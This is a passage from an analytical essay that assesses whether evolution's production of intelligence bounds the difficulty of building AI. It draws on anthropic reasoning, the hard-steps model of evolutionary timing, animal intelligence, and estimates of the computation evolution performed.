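The middle hypothesis does best when the last two columns are multiplied. In a comment on the essay, Shulman doubts its more specific estimates but accepts that they may be right to within a few orders of magnitude.

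In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) finds a similar peak in a model where some civilizations release self-spreading machines that make galaxies uninhabitable. If galaxies produce such machines at a rate λ, the share of the universe still habitable today is e^(−kλ), where k depends on how fast the machines spread and how long they have had to spread. Kipping assumes that observers arise in proportion to λ, so the number of observers today is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This number is largest when λ = 1/k, at which point about 63 percent of the universe is already uninhabitable. By contrast, Kipping finds that under SSA, very little can be inferred from the mere fact that we exist in a habitable region.

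These calculations give the evolutionary argument less support than they seem to, because they estimate how many stars produce civilizations, not how often life leads to intelligence. One civilization per 10²⁰ stars could mean either that life is extremely rare but usually becomes intelligent, or that life is common but almost never becomes intelligent. Only the first possibility is encouraging for engineers.

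The absence of visible alien civilizations also affects what SIA implies about the future. The economist Robin Hanson used the term Great Filter for whatever stops nearly all stars from producing a civilization that spreads through space. Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* divides the filter into the probability of reaching our stage and the probability of expanding from there. Since we see no other civilizations, their product must be very small. SIA favours worlds in which many civilizations reach our stage, so it makes the first probability large and the second tiny. The main barrier would then lie ahead of us, perhaps because civilizations destroy themselves or because interstellar travel is impossible.

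This shift can be surprisingly large. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, concludes that SIA reliably raises the estimated risk of human extinction. In a passage that Xu quotes, Grace writes that even someone who initially gave a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter lies ahead would become fairly confident that it does. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, apply the same reasoning to travel speed. Someone evenly divided between maximum speeds of 10 and 90 percent of the speed of light should become 99.9 percent sure of the lower one, because slower expansion leaves room for about a thousand times as many civilizations at our stage. Olson and Ord regard the shift as strong enough to count as a falsifiable prediction about technology, and therefore as a test of SIA. A sky survey could partly reverse the shift, even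 if it found no other civilizations.

A late filter supports the premise that intelligence evolves easily, but it can count against the feasibility of very powerful AI. Shulman and Bostrom report Grace's point that advanced AI should be better at overcoming barriers to interstellar travel. If something still stops almost every civilization from expanding, one explanation is that such AI is not feasible.

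### Simulations and infinite worlds

The reasoning about a late filter assumes that people with our observations live only on young planets. Bostrom's simulation argument challenges this assumption. Its conclusion is that at least one of three things is true: civilizations like ours almost never reach technological maturity, mature civilizations almost never run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The argument assumes that simulated people could be conscious.

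The argument alone does not establish which of the three is true. SIA strongly favours the third, because a civilization that spread across galaxies could simulate far more people with our observations than could ever live on young planets. Xu, whose post draws on interviews with Shulman, considers a case in which expansion and simulation would produce a trillion times as many such people per galaxy as there would be if civilizations were common but never expanded. SIA then favours expansion by a trillion to one, which removes the reason for expecting a late filter.

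The number of simulated people is limited by the resources available for computing. Once civilizations are common enough to claim most of those resources, making intelligence still easier to evolve adds few observers. SIA therefore rules out extreme rarity but gives little reason to favour any one frequency within a wide range of higher ones. Shulman and Bostrom add that this version of the reasoning also directly supports the feasibility of AI, since advanced AI would make it easier to create huge simulated populations.

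SIA favors infinite worlds even more strongly. If you give any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises that probability to 1. Both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence would then produce infinitely many civilizations, so the ratio between them is no longer 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that in such worlds SSA and SIA both need a measure, a rule for weighting an infinite collection of observers. A measure based on the density of observers could restore the ratio, but SIA does not supply one.

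### The case for and against each rule

The main defence of SSA is that science in a very large universe seems to need something like it. In a large enough universe, every possible observation has an observer, and some of these are "freak observers" whose evidence is wildly misleading. The fact that somebody has seen a certain result therefore fits every theory. But if you reason as if you were a random observer, you should expect to see what is typical, so your observations can support one theory over another. Neal (2006) acknowledges the force of this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* before proposing a different approach. Defenders of SIA can also accept the argument. Olum uses SSA and SIA together, so the dispute is about whether to add SIA to SSA.

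The best-known reason for adding SIA to SSA is that it cancels the doomsday argument. About 60 billion people had been born when Olum wrote. Suppose humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion. Under SSA, being among the first 60 billion is a thousand times more likely if the total is small, so an initial 1 percent probability of an early end becomes about 91 percent. SIA multiplies the odds of the larger total by a thousand, which returns the probability of an early end to 1 percent. Olum also describes a stranger result of using SSA alone. People threatened by a supernova could make it less likely by resolving to colonize space if the supernova happened, because a vast future population would make their early position improbable.

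*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every view other than the self-indication assumption (SIA) must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. Bostrom and Ćirković disagree in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. They favour a theory in which a person's reference class can change with what that person knows, and they think this makes the doomsday argument inconclusive even without SIA.

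Their main objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers, and are about to run an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times as likely. Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right, but suggests that a theory might deserve a lower initial probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes.

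Bostrom and Ćirković reply with a second version in which the two universes are the same size and differ only in their density of observers. Civilizations are so sparse in both that none is likely to see another. The philosopher bets on the populous theory and loses. The experiment has one chance in a million of being wrong, so the physicists propose repeating it. The philosopher still thinks the populous theory is a million times as likely as its rival, and bets on it again.

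This version closely resembles the choice between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, which also differ in how densely civilizations fill the universe. Anyone who uses SIA to defend the evolutionary argument reasons as the philosopher does, and would reach the same conclusion before learning any biology. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, considers SIA the better rule and thinks its supporters should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. But Kipping notes that this kind of reasoning still has no definitive theory, so an argument about AI that needs SIA rests on a disputed principle.

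Some decision theories give similar practical advice without relying on SIA. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* explains that if civilizations like ours are 10¹⁰ times as common, a choice that all of them make in the same way matters 10¹⁰ times as much. People who care about total consequences should then act as if civilizations were common, whether or not they believe it. Xu and Shulman also prefer a decision-based approach. However, the evolutionary argument requires a reason to believe that intelligence evolves easily, not just a reason to act as if it does.

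### Evidence that could have been different

SSA can still give such a reason if the evidence goes beyond the bare fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, which bats and some other animals use to find their way by listening for echoes. Suppose that it evolves on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. People don't need echolocating animals to exist, so they could easily have found none on Earth. Finding some makes the 100 percent hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 1 percent hypothesis.

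The evolution of intelligence left evidence of this kind too. Observers must find that every innovation their intelligence required appeared at least once among their ancestors, but they need not find similar abilities in distantly related animals, or that their evolution took any particular share of the time their planet can support life.

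## What animal intelligence and the timing of evolution add

People could have existed on a planet with no other clever animals, so the clever animals on Earth are evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Their intelligence is an example of convergent evolution, in which similar traits appear independently in separate lineages.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The simpler the last common ancestor of two clever animals was, the more of their intelligence must have evolved twice. Shulman and Bostrom give these dates and abilities:

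| Animal | Last common ancestor with people | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, passing on patterns of tool use, deceiving rivals about hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, number sense, recognizing themselves in a mirror |

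Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, although the ancestor they share with people was a tiny wormlike creature. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, which she used to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

More recent research broadly supports these claims. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, report that many species use tools, that wolves, dogs and monkeys follow another animal's gaze, and that even animals with only a nerve net can learn simple things. They also cite a 2019 review by Roth and Dicke, who found no higher mental ability in people that lacks precursors in other animals. But a precursor can fall far short of the full ability. For example, alarm calls may be a precursor of language, but they are far simpler than conversation.

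These animals make it hard to believe that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from primitive nervous systems to complex brains, because a one-in-a-billion accident would probably have happened only in the human line. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of the ways it could be hard, so ruling out one of them lowers the total. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to each of three bottlenecks (the first neurons, complex animal brains and human-level reasoning) and a 70 percent chance that there is no bottleneck. Ruling out the bottleneck at complex animal brains raises the chance that there is none to 70/90, or about 78 percent.

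### Where luck could still hide

Convergent evolution is not evidence of how much luck was needed before the lineages separated. Biologists think image-forming eyes evolved perhaps forty times, so eyes are a standard example of a trait that evolves easily. But all eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and their development relies on some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of the ancestor of people and octopuses could likewise have been essential to later intelligence and extremely improbable. That ancestor also had neurons, which in their account evolved only once. Computer models of single neurons predict the neurons' behaviour impressively well, but they may lack something subtle that matters.

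Lineages on one planet also share its geology, its Sun and its history of asteroid impacts. Luck in these shared conditions is less of a problem for the evolutionary argument, because an engineer can design a mind without needing a stable climate.

Clever animals may also think in ways that do not scale up. Chess programs beat every human player, yet programmers cannot easily adapt the programs' methods to other tasks. If an octopus's brain is similarly limited, its evolution is weak evidence about how hard it is to produce human-level intelligence, even if the animal seems flexible.

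The largest gap in the evidence is at the last stage, because no other living species has human-level intelligence. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes one way this stage could have been very hard. Some linguists think human language depends on an operation that combines two items into a set, and that people can repeat this operation to build sentences of any complexity. If this ability required a particular combination of genetic variants that were useless separately, natural selection could not have assembled that combination gradually.

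Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, also regard language as a major barrier, along with the genetic code. Their "algorithmic bottleneck" requires a code, machinery that reads the code, and a loop in which the code specifies its own reader. DNA, for example, encodes the molecules that translate it. The code and its reader are of little use without each other, so they have to develop together, and Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads past the bottleneck. Even if they are right about language, engineers can get around the barrier by training machines on text that people have already written.

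That no second species has reached human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the last stage was hard. The first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so, as people have by taking over the niche of the dominant tool user and causing mass extinctions. Mills and colleagues add that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

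### Carter's coincidence

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion from how late people appeared. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in another billion years or so. Intelligence therefore took most of the available time to evolve. This is odd, because the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star depend on different processes.

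Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if a planet stayed habitable forever. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should expect to have evolved when the Earth was young. The average could be about the same as the Sun's lifetime, but only by coincidence. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would often do so near the end of their habitable period. Carter therefore concluded that the average is probably much longer and that intelligent life is rare.

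His conclusion depends on the probabilities a person assigns before looking at the evidence. Suppose the average could be anything from one year to 10²⁰ years, with every factor of ten equally likely. Discarding everything below a billion years leaves eleven factors of ten, and the average is longer than ten billion years in ten of them. If the range stopped at 10¹¹ years instead, only two factors of ten would remain, and the average would be longer than ten billion years in one of them.

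Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned this reasoning into a statistical model of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They also gave each factor of ten in the expected waiting times equal prior probability. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all four transitions would happen before Earth became uninhabitable. After this correction, making the transitions harder does not make the observed dates arbitrarily improbable. They find that the expected waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that any limits on the range of waiting times are an assumption, and that several kinds of evidence could reverse the result, including evidence that a transition happened more than once or that something other than chance caused the long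 delays.

### Picking locks against the clock

We can infer much more from the dates about the number of improbable steps than about how improbable each one was. Robin Hanson explained why in 1998 with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, the times taken would show fairly clearly which lock was which. But suppose many people try, each has only one hour for all five locks, and we hear only about those who succeed. A typical success might take 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks still stand out, but the three hard ones look alike. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

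A hard step in evolution is like a hard lock: its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, sets out the mathematics. If a step takes β years on average and β is very large, the chance that it happens within t years is about t/β. For n such steps in a fixed order, the chance of finishing them all within t years is about

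tⁿ / (n! × β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ)

To find the chance that a planet finished by time t, given that it finished within its habitable period T, we divide this expression by the same expression with T in place of t. All the β terms cancel:

P(finished by t) = (t/T)ⁿ

The expected timing depends on the number of steps, n, but not on their difficulty. On average, the last step finishes at nT/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1) before the planet becomes uninhabitable at time T. The average gap between steps is also T/(n + 1).

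Hanson assumed that Earth had 1.1 billion habitable years left, which means people appeared after 4.5 of 5.6 billion years, or about 80 percent of the way through. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is 0.80⁷, or about 21 percent, so the timing isn't especially surprising. The chance falls quickly as the number of steps grows, and it falls faster if Earth will stay habitable for longer.

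| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as we did, with 1.1 billion years left | The same, with 1.86 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 71% |
| 3 | 51% | 35% |
| 7 | 21% | 9% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |

The longer estimate comes from *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024). Most earlier models predicted that as the Sun brightened, chemical reactions with rock would remove carbon dioxide from the air until land plants starved, in about a billion years. Graham and colleagues find that if these reactions depend only weakly on temperature, the carbon dioxide lasts longer and the plants die of heat instead, after as much as 1.86 billion years.

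Setting the time left equal to its average, T/(n + 1), gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. The estimate is about four if 1.1 billion years are left and between two and three if 1.86 billion are left. Carter originally suggested only one or two hard steps because he believed that about five billion years remained. By 2007 he favoured five or six, partly because the origins of complex cells, sex and large animals seemed to be roughly evenly spaced. He also warned against taking a close match too seriously, because the gaps between hard steps vary so much.

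The model also implies that a short period is unlikely to contain many hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was at most one in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Suppose the last of seven hard steps has just finished. The other six are then scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them falls in the last six million is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8 percent. So human brains are very unlikely to have needed a long series of improbable inventions after that split. They could still have needed one, and the model does not limit how improbable it was.

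The model also leaves out evolutionary dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first design to appear takes over and usually cannot develop into a human-level brain. Intelligence would then be rare, yet where it did evolve, the timing would be much the same as on Earth. The timing argument and the argument from convergence could therefore both fail to rule out that intelligence depended on an early accident in the design of neurons.

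Small stars pose a different problem for the model because they burn much longer than the Sun. With seven hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is ten million times as likely to produce intelligence, so it is strange that we orbit a star like the Sun so early in the universe's history. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calculate that over 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They suggest that expanding alien civilizations will eventually fill the universe and prevent later ones from evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict instead that planets around the smallest stars are uninhabitable. Either explanation could solve the problem, but each adds an assumption that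 astronomers have not confirmed.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could not think of a reason why it would have arrived so late if it did. In a 2025 article in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues say they think Earth's changing environment explains the delay. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major innovation appeared fairly soon after the planet became suitable for it.

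The main example is oxygen. The air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and the level did not settle near its present value until about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88 percent. By this measure, Earth has been suitable for people for only the last 9 percent or so of its history. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but they too probably could not have evolved during the first half of Earth's history.

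Mills and colleagues also have to explain why the major innovations seem to have happened only once, since biologists often take this as a sign that a step is improbable. The first lineage to succeed may have occupied the niche and kept out competitors, or other lineages may have succeeded but died out without leaving recognizable fossils. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned captured bacteria into permanent photosynthetic structures only once, in the ancestors of algae and plants. They now know of an amoeba whose ancestors did something very similar about 100 million years ago. There are only three known living species of these amoebas, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

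Carter had anticipated the point about oxygen, arguing in 2007 that living things produced it, so its rise may itself have been a hard step or the result of one. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time. They accept that if the rise was not inevitable, improbable geological steps would replace the biological ones. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they propose a way to test their view. If they are right, astronomers should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

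In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson distinguishes four ways a step can happen. In an "enable" step, life waits for conditions to change. A "delay" step takes a roughly fixed time. A "try-try" step is a repeated search with a constant chance of success, like picking a lock. In a "try-once" step, the system falls into one state and stays there, whether or not the state was the right one. Mills and colleagues explain Earth's history with "enable" and "delay" steps, and Hanson grants that any single innovation could have happened that way.

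Hanson objects that Mills and colleagues leave two facts unexplained. The first is that the gaps between the major innovations are similar to each other and to the time Earth has left. This is expected if the innovations were hard try-try steps, and would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. The second is that the universe looks empty. If people are a likely result on planets like Earth, most of the Great Filter must lie ahead of us, and he complains that Mills and colleagues do not discuss what it could be.

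The spacing of hard steps in evolution is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. The gaps between these steps vary widely even when the model is correct, and researchers chose the list of steps knowing when they happened. The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is a stronger objection, but it concerns the whole path from lifeless chemistry to space travel and does not show which part is improbable.

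If Mills and colleagues are right, the evolutionary argument's premise that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce is true. The billions of years before intelligence appeared would also be weak evidence about how hard minds are to design, since the delay would reflect a lack of breathable air, which a computer does not need. If Carter and Hanson are right, the premise is false for the path as a whole. A narrower version of the argument can still hold if it starts from early nervous systems and leaves out the origin of life and of complex cells. Convergent evolution supports this version up to the level of crows and octopuses, and the timing evidence allows at most one hard step near the end of the path.

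### Turning luck into a multiplier

If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, rerunning one planet's history will usually fail to produce it, so the computation evolution performed on Earth is not a safe upper bound on what AI could require. Ege Erdil raised this problem in the forum discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Multiplying the computation by the number of planets needed for one success would correct the bound, but in an infinite universe that number could be arbitrarily large, which would make the bound useless.

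One reply is that many separate searches are much less useful than one long search. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, attributes this reply to John Schulman. Erdil used the hard-steps formula to calculate the difference. For the same amount of computation, a hundred planets have a hundred times one planet's chance of success, while a single planet that stays habitable a hundred times as long has about 100ⁿ times the chance if there are n hard steps, because each new step builds on the earlier ones.

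Erdil estimated from Hanson's work on alien civilizations that about one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilization that expands through space. With n hard steps, raising that chance to roughly even odds requires 10^(20/n) times as much time, and therefore computation. The multiplier is only a hundred with ten hard steps, as Erdil assumed, but about 2,000 with six, five million with three and 10²⁰ with one. It grows as the number of steps falls because each step must be less likely for the overall chance to stay the same.

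Ahuja and Schmidt summarize Erdil's correction as an increase of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise a common estimate of evolution's computation from 10⁴¹ to as much as 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The correction could be larger. Six orders of magnitude corresponds to slightly more than three hard steps, but if Earth has 1.86 billion habitable years left, the best estimate is 2.4 steps, which implies more than eight orders of magnitude.

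The correction could also be zero. Erdil suggests that if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last few million years, they appeared too quickly to include a hard step. In his view, a hard step from apes to humans would imply about a hundred hard steps in total, which does not fit the rest of Earth's history. His conclusion is stricter than Shulman and Bostrom's limit of one recent step, and it assumes that the step was not possible before there were apes. If any large-brained animal could have taken the same step, it had been possible for much longer, and one hard step could have been completed recently without implying a hundred others.

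Erdil's formula also includes luck that engineers do not need. Most of the factor of 10²⁰ may come from the origin of life, which nobody has to repeat to build a computer program. On the other hand, the formula assumes that a longer search always helps, but more time does not help a search that has reached a dead end. If only one early nervous system in a million could develop into a human-level brain, engineers who reran evolution would have to restart it from that point about a million times, however long each run lasted.

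## How much computation it would take to repeat evolution

Any correction for luck has to start from an estimate of how much computation evolution performed on Earth. In the two best-known estimates, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) and Cotra (2020) count only the activity of nervous systems and assume that a single rerun of Earth's history would succeed.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom leave out everything before the first nervous systems because they think the key insights for AI lie in how nervous systems are built. This excludes most living things. About 5×10³⁰ bacteria and other simple cells are alive today, compared with 10¹⁹ insects and fewer than 10¹⁰ people. The choice is debatable, and they mention Eric Baum's view that some relevant progress came earlier, when genomes became organized in a way that made later evolution more effective.

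Shulman and Bostrom count neurons because testing a candidate plausibly means simulating its brain. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, a deliberately high estimate. They multiply this by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans), for a total of 10²⁵. Humans add very little, since there were fewer than 10⁷ of them before farming, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

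To replay a billion years of this activity in one year, the computer has to run 10²⁵ neurons at a billion times their natural speed. Every second, it must simulate 10³⁴ seconds of single-neuron activity. The computation this takes depends on how detailed the neuron model is. The table multiplies Shulman and Bostrom's figures for the computation per neuron by 10³⁴ to get a rate, then multiplies that rate by the 3×10⁷ seconds in a year to get a total.

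| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s needed for a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3×10⁴¹ to 3×10⁴² |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3×10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4×10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4×10⁵⁰ to 4×10⁵¹ |

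Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. The least demanding models they mention need 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10³⁴ FLOP/s. To get 10³¹, a model would have to simulate about 17 minutes of a neuron's activity with a single arithmetic operation.

The slip affects their conclusion that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to improve by an order of magnitude. A century at that pace adds almost fifteen orders of magnitude, for a total of about 10³¹. The conclusion is therefore only barely true of the low end they printed. It is clearly true of the corrected low end, 10³⁴, which would take about 120 years to reach, while 10⁴⁴ would take nearly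 190. They add that more hardware or longer runs could contribute a few more orders of magnitude, but that would be enough within a century only at the very bottom of the range.

### Counting worms

Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her hypotheses is that training will take as much computation as all animals' brains have performed since the first neurons. Sempere (2022) quotes her full derivation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

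Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first neurons to when animals separated from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 2×10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶. She bases her estimate of the computation performed at any one time on nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive today, and she assumes each performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Taking the middle of the range gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all nematodes.

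The people alive today add up to nearly as much, because seven billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each make 7×10²⁴. But there were far fewer people, or none, for almost all of this time, whereas the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as a creature with the computing power of a nematode, in a population of 10²¹:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ creatures × 10⁴ FLOP/s per creature = 10⁴¹ FLOP

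Cotra's estimate is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, though the two estimates count different animals. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons, so 10⁴ FLOP/s per nematode comes to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, simulating Shulman and Bostrom's neurons would take 10⁴³ FLOP. This is a hundred times Cotra's figure because they count about thirty times as many neurons over a period three times as long. That difference is much smaller than the ten orders of magnitude between the computation needed for the simplest and the most detailed models of a neuron. The estimates therefore differ mostly in how much of a neuron's behaviour they assume a simulation has to reproduce, and the fossil record can't be used to determine how much is necessary.

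### What a better search could save

Engineers could search more efficiently than nature did by rewarding reasoning directly and testing far fewer candidates. Cotra points out that the number of animals alive at any time depends on how many their habitat can feed, so natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search needs. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can drown in a flood while a stupid one thrives. Natural selection therefore takes many trials to pick out a small improvement that an engineer could measure under controlled conditions.

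Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could plausibly judge a creature's competence in far fewer operations than it would take to simulate its brain for its whole life. Replacing a one-month life with a thirty-second test would cut the computation by nearly five orders of magnitude. But a test that short would miss any ability that depends on long experience, and the ability to learn from long experience may be much of what human intelligence is.

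Gradient methods might save even more computation. An engineer would need a billion trials to learn the separate effects of a billion possible changes by trying them one at a time. Calculating a gradient gives approximately the same information for a few times the computation of a single trial. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of gradients, because natural selection tests many mutations at once in a large population. Gradients also require a score that changes smoothly as the program changes, unlike whether an animal leaves offspring.

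Another of Cotra's hypotheses assumes a search similar to evolution, over a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. According to a summary by Epoch AI, gradients make this search much more efficient than evolution. Its median requirement is about 10³³ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the figure for evolution. But that gap comes from assumptions about how training scales, since nobody has run both searches and compared them.

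Shulman and Bostrom decline to estimate the total saving in computation, writing only that it "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", and they find no basis for a better estimate. Estimating it is hard because the individual savings multiply, so moderate uncertainty about each makes the total enormously uncertain. Some savings also overlap, because an engineer who has removed the noise from a test gains less from repeating it. Most importantly, the total depends on how programs for intelligence are distributed among all possible programs, which we were supposed to learn about from the evolutionary argument.

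With this much uncertainty, the argument can't establish whether rerunning evolution is already feasible or never will be. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce the largest total in the table to 4×10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than the largest training run known in mid-2026 used. It would reduce the smallest total to 3×10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single V100 chip could perform in five minutes. A saving of five orders of magnitude would leave between 3×10³⁶ and 4×10⁴⁶ FLOP, at least several billion times more than anyone has used.

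### The cost of a world

Both estimates cover brains but not the world they live in. Sempere objects that neurons respond to stimuli, so anyone simulating them also has to compute those stimuli. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player.

Jennifer Lin made a similar objection in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarize. Lin argues that rerunning evolution would need a complex environment, a set of possible brain designs as varied as the one evolution explored, and simulated bodies with senses and limbs to connect the brains to the environment. Judging by existing virtual reality, Lin does not expect this to be a technological obstacle, but thinks it could take up a significant share of the computation.

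The environment's share of the computation depends on how detailed the simulated world is. Sempere's example of a world that takes little computation is the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5×10¹¹ FLOP/s. His example of one that takes much more is a planet with an atmosphere as detailed as those in weather models. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running a Minecraft computer for a billion years would take 5×10²⁷ FLOP and running an atmospheric simulator for that long would take 4×10²⁹ FLOP, both negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

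These figures understate the computation needed for the environment, because one game world could not house 10²¹ creatures. A fairer comparison allots the environment as much computation as the brains. Cotra's 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the brains, spread over the Earth's 5×10¹⁴ square metres, comes to 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per square metre, which is enough for one Minecraft computer per 25 square metres of land and sea. Simulating the planet in that much detail would therefore only double the total. If every worm needed its own Minecraft computer, however, the total would rise to 5×10⁴⁸ FLOP.

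Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find the simplest environment in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up after about fifteen hours. They could not decide how small the planet could be, which species mattered or which periods to skip. They also noticed that simplifying the environment undermines the appeal of the evolutionary estimate, which is that it rests on something that actually happened. An estimate for a smaller, simpler Earth rests on a guess about what would have been enough for intelligence to evolve.

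Without simplification, the estimated computation becomes absurdly large. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes simulating life at the level of molecules, because evolution acts by changing DNA. The essay assumes 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, and a factor of a million for other life and the environment, for a total of 10⁴⁴ atoms. At one operation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the simulation would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The essay gives 10⁷⁰, apparently by mistake, and Ahuja and Schmidt use the corrected figure.

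Even 10⁶⁰ is far too low for a real molecular simulation. Such simulations usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so each atom would need at least 10¹⁵ operations per simulated second rather than one. But the figure could also be too high for repeating the evolution of intelligence, because the factor of a million has no stated basis and hardly any of those atoms' movements can have mattered. It is best read as an estimate of the computation needed if we knew nothing about which details to leave out.

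### Checks from energy

Another approach, which avoids counting animals, starts from the amount of energy that reaches the Earth. This amount is well known, and because computation uses energy, it limits how much computation evolution can have performed. Ege Erdil used this method in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, and Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps.

The calculation relies on Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is the Boltzmann constant, 1.4×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, the minimum is 3×10⁻²³ joules. The Earth's energy budget is about 4×10²⁴ joules a year, enough for 10⁴⁷ erasures.

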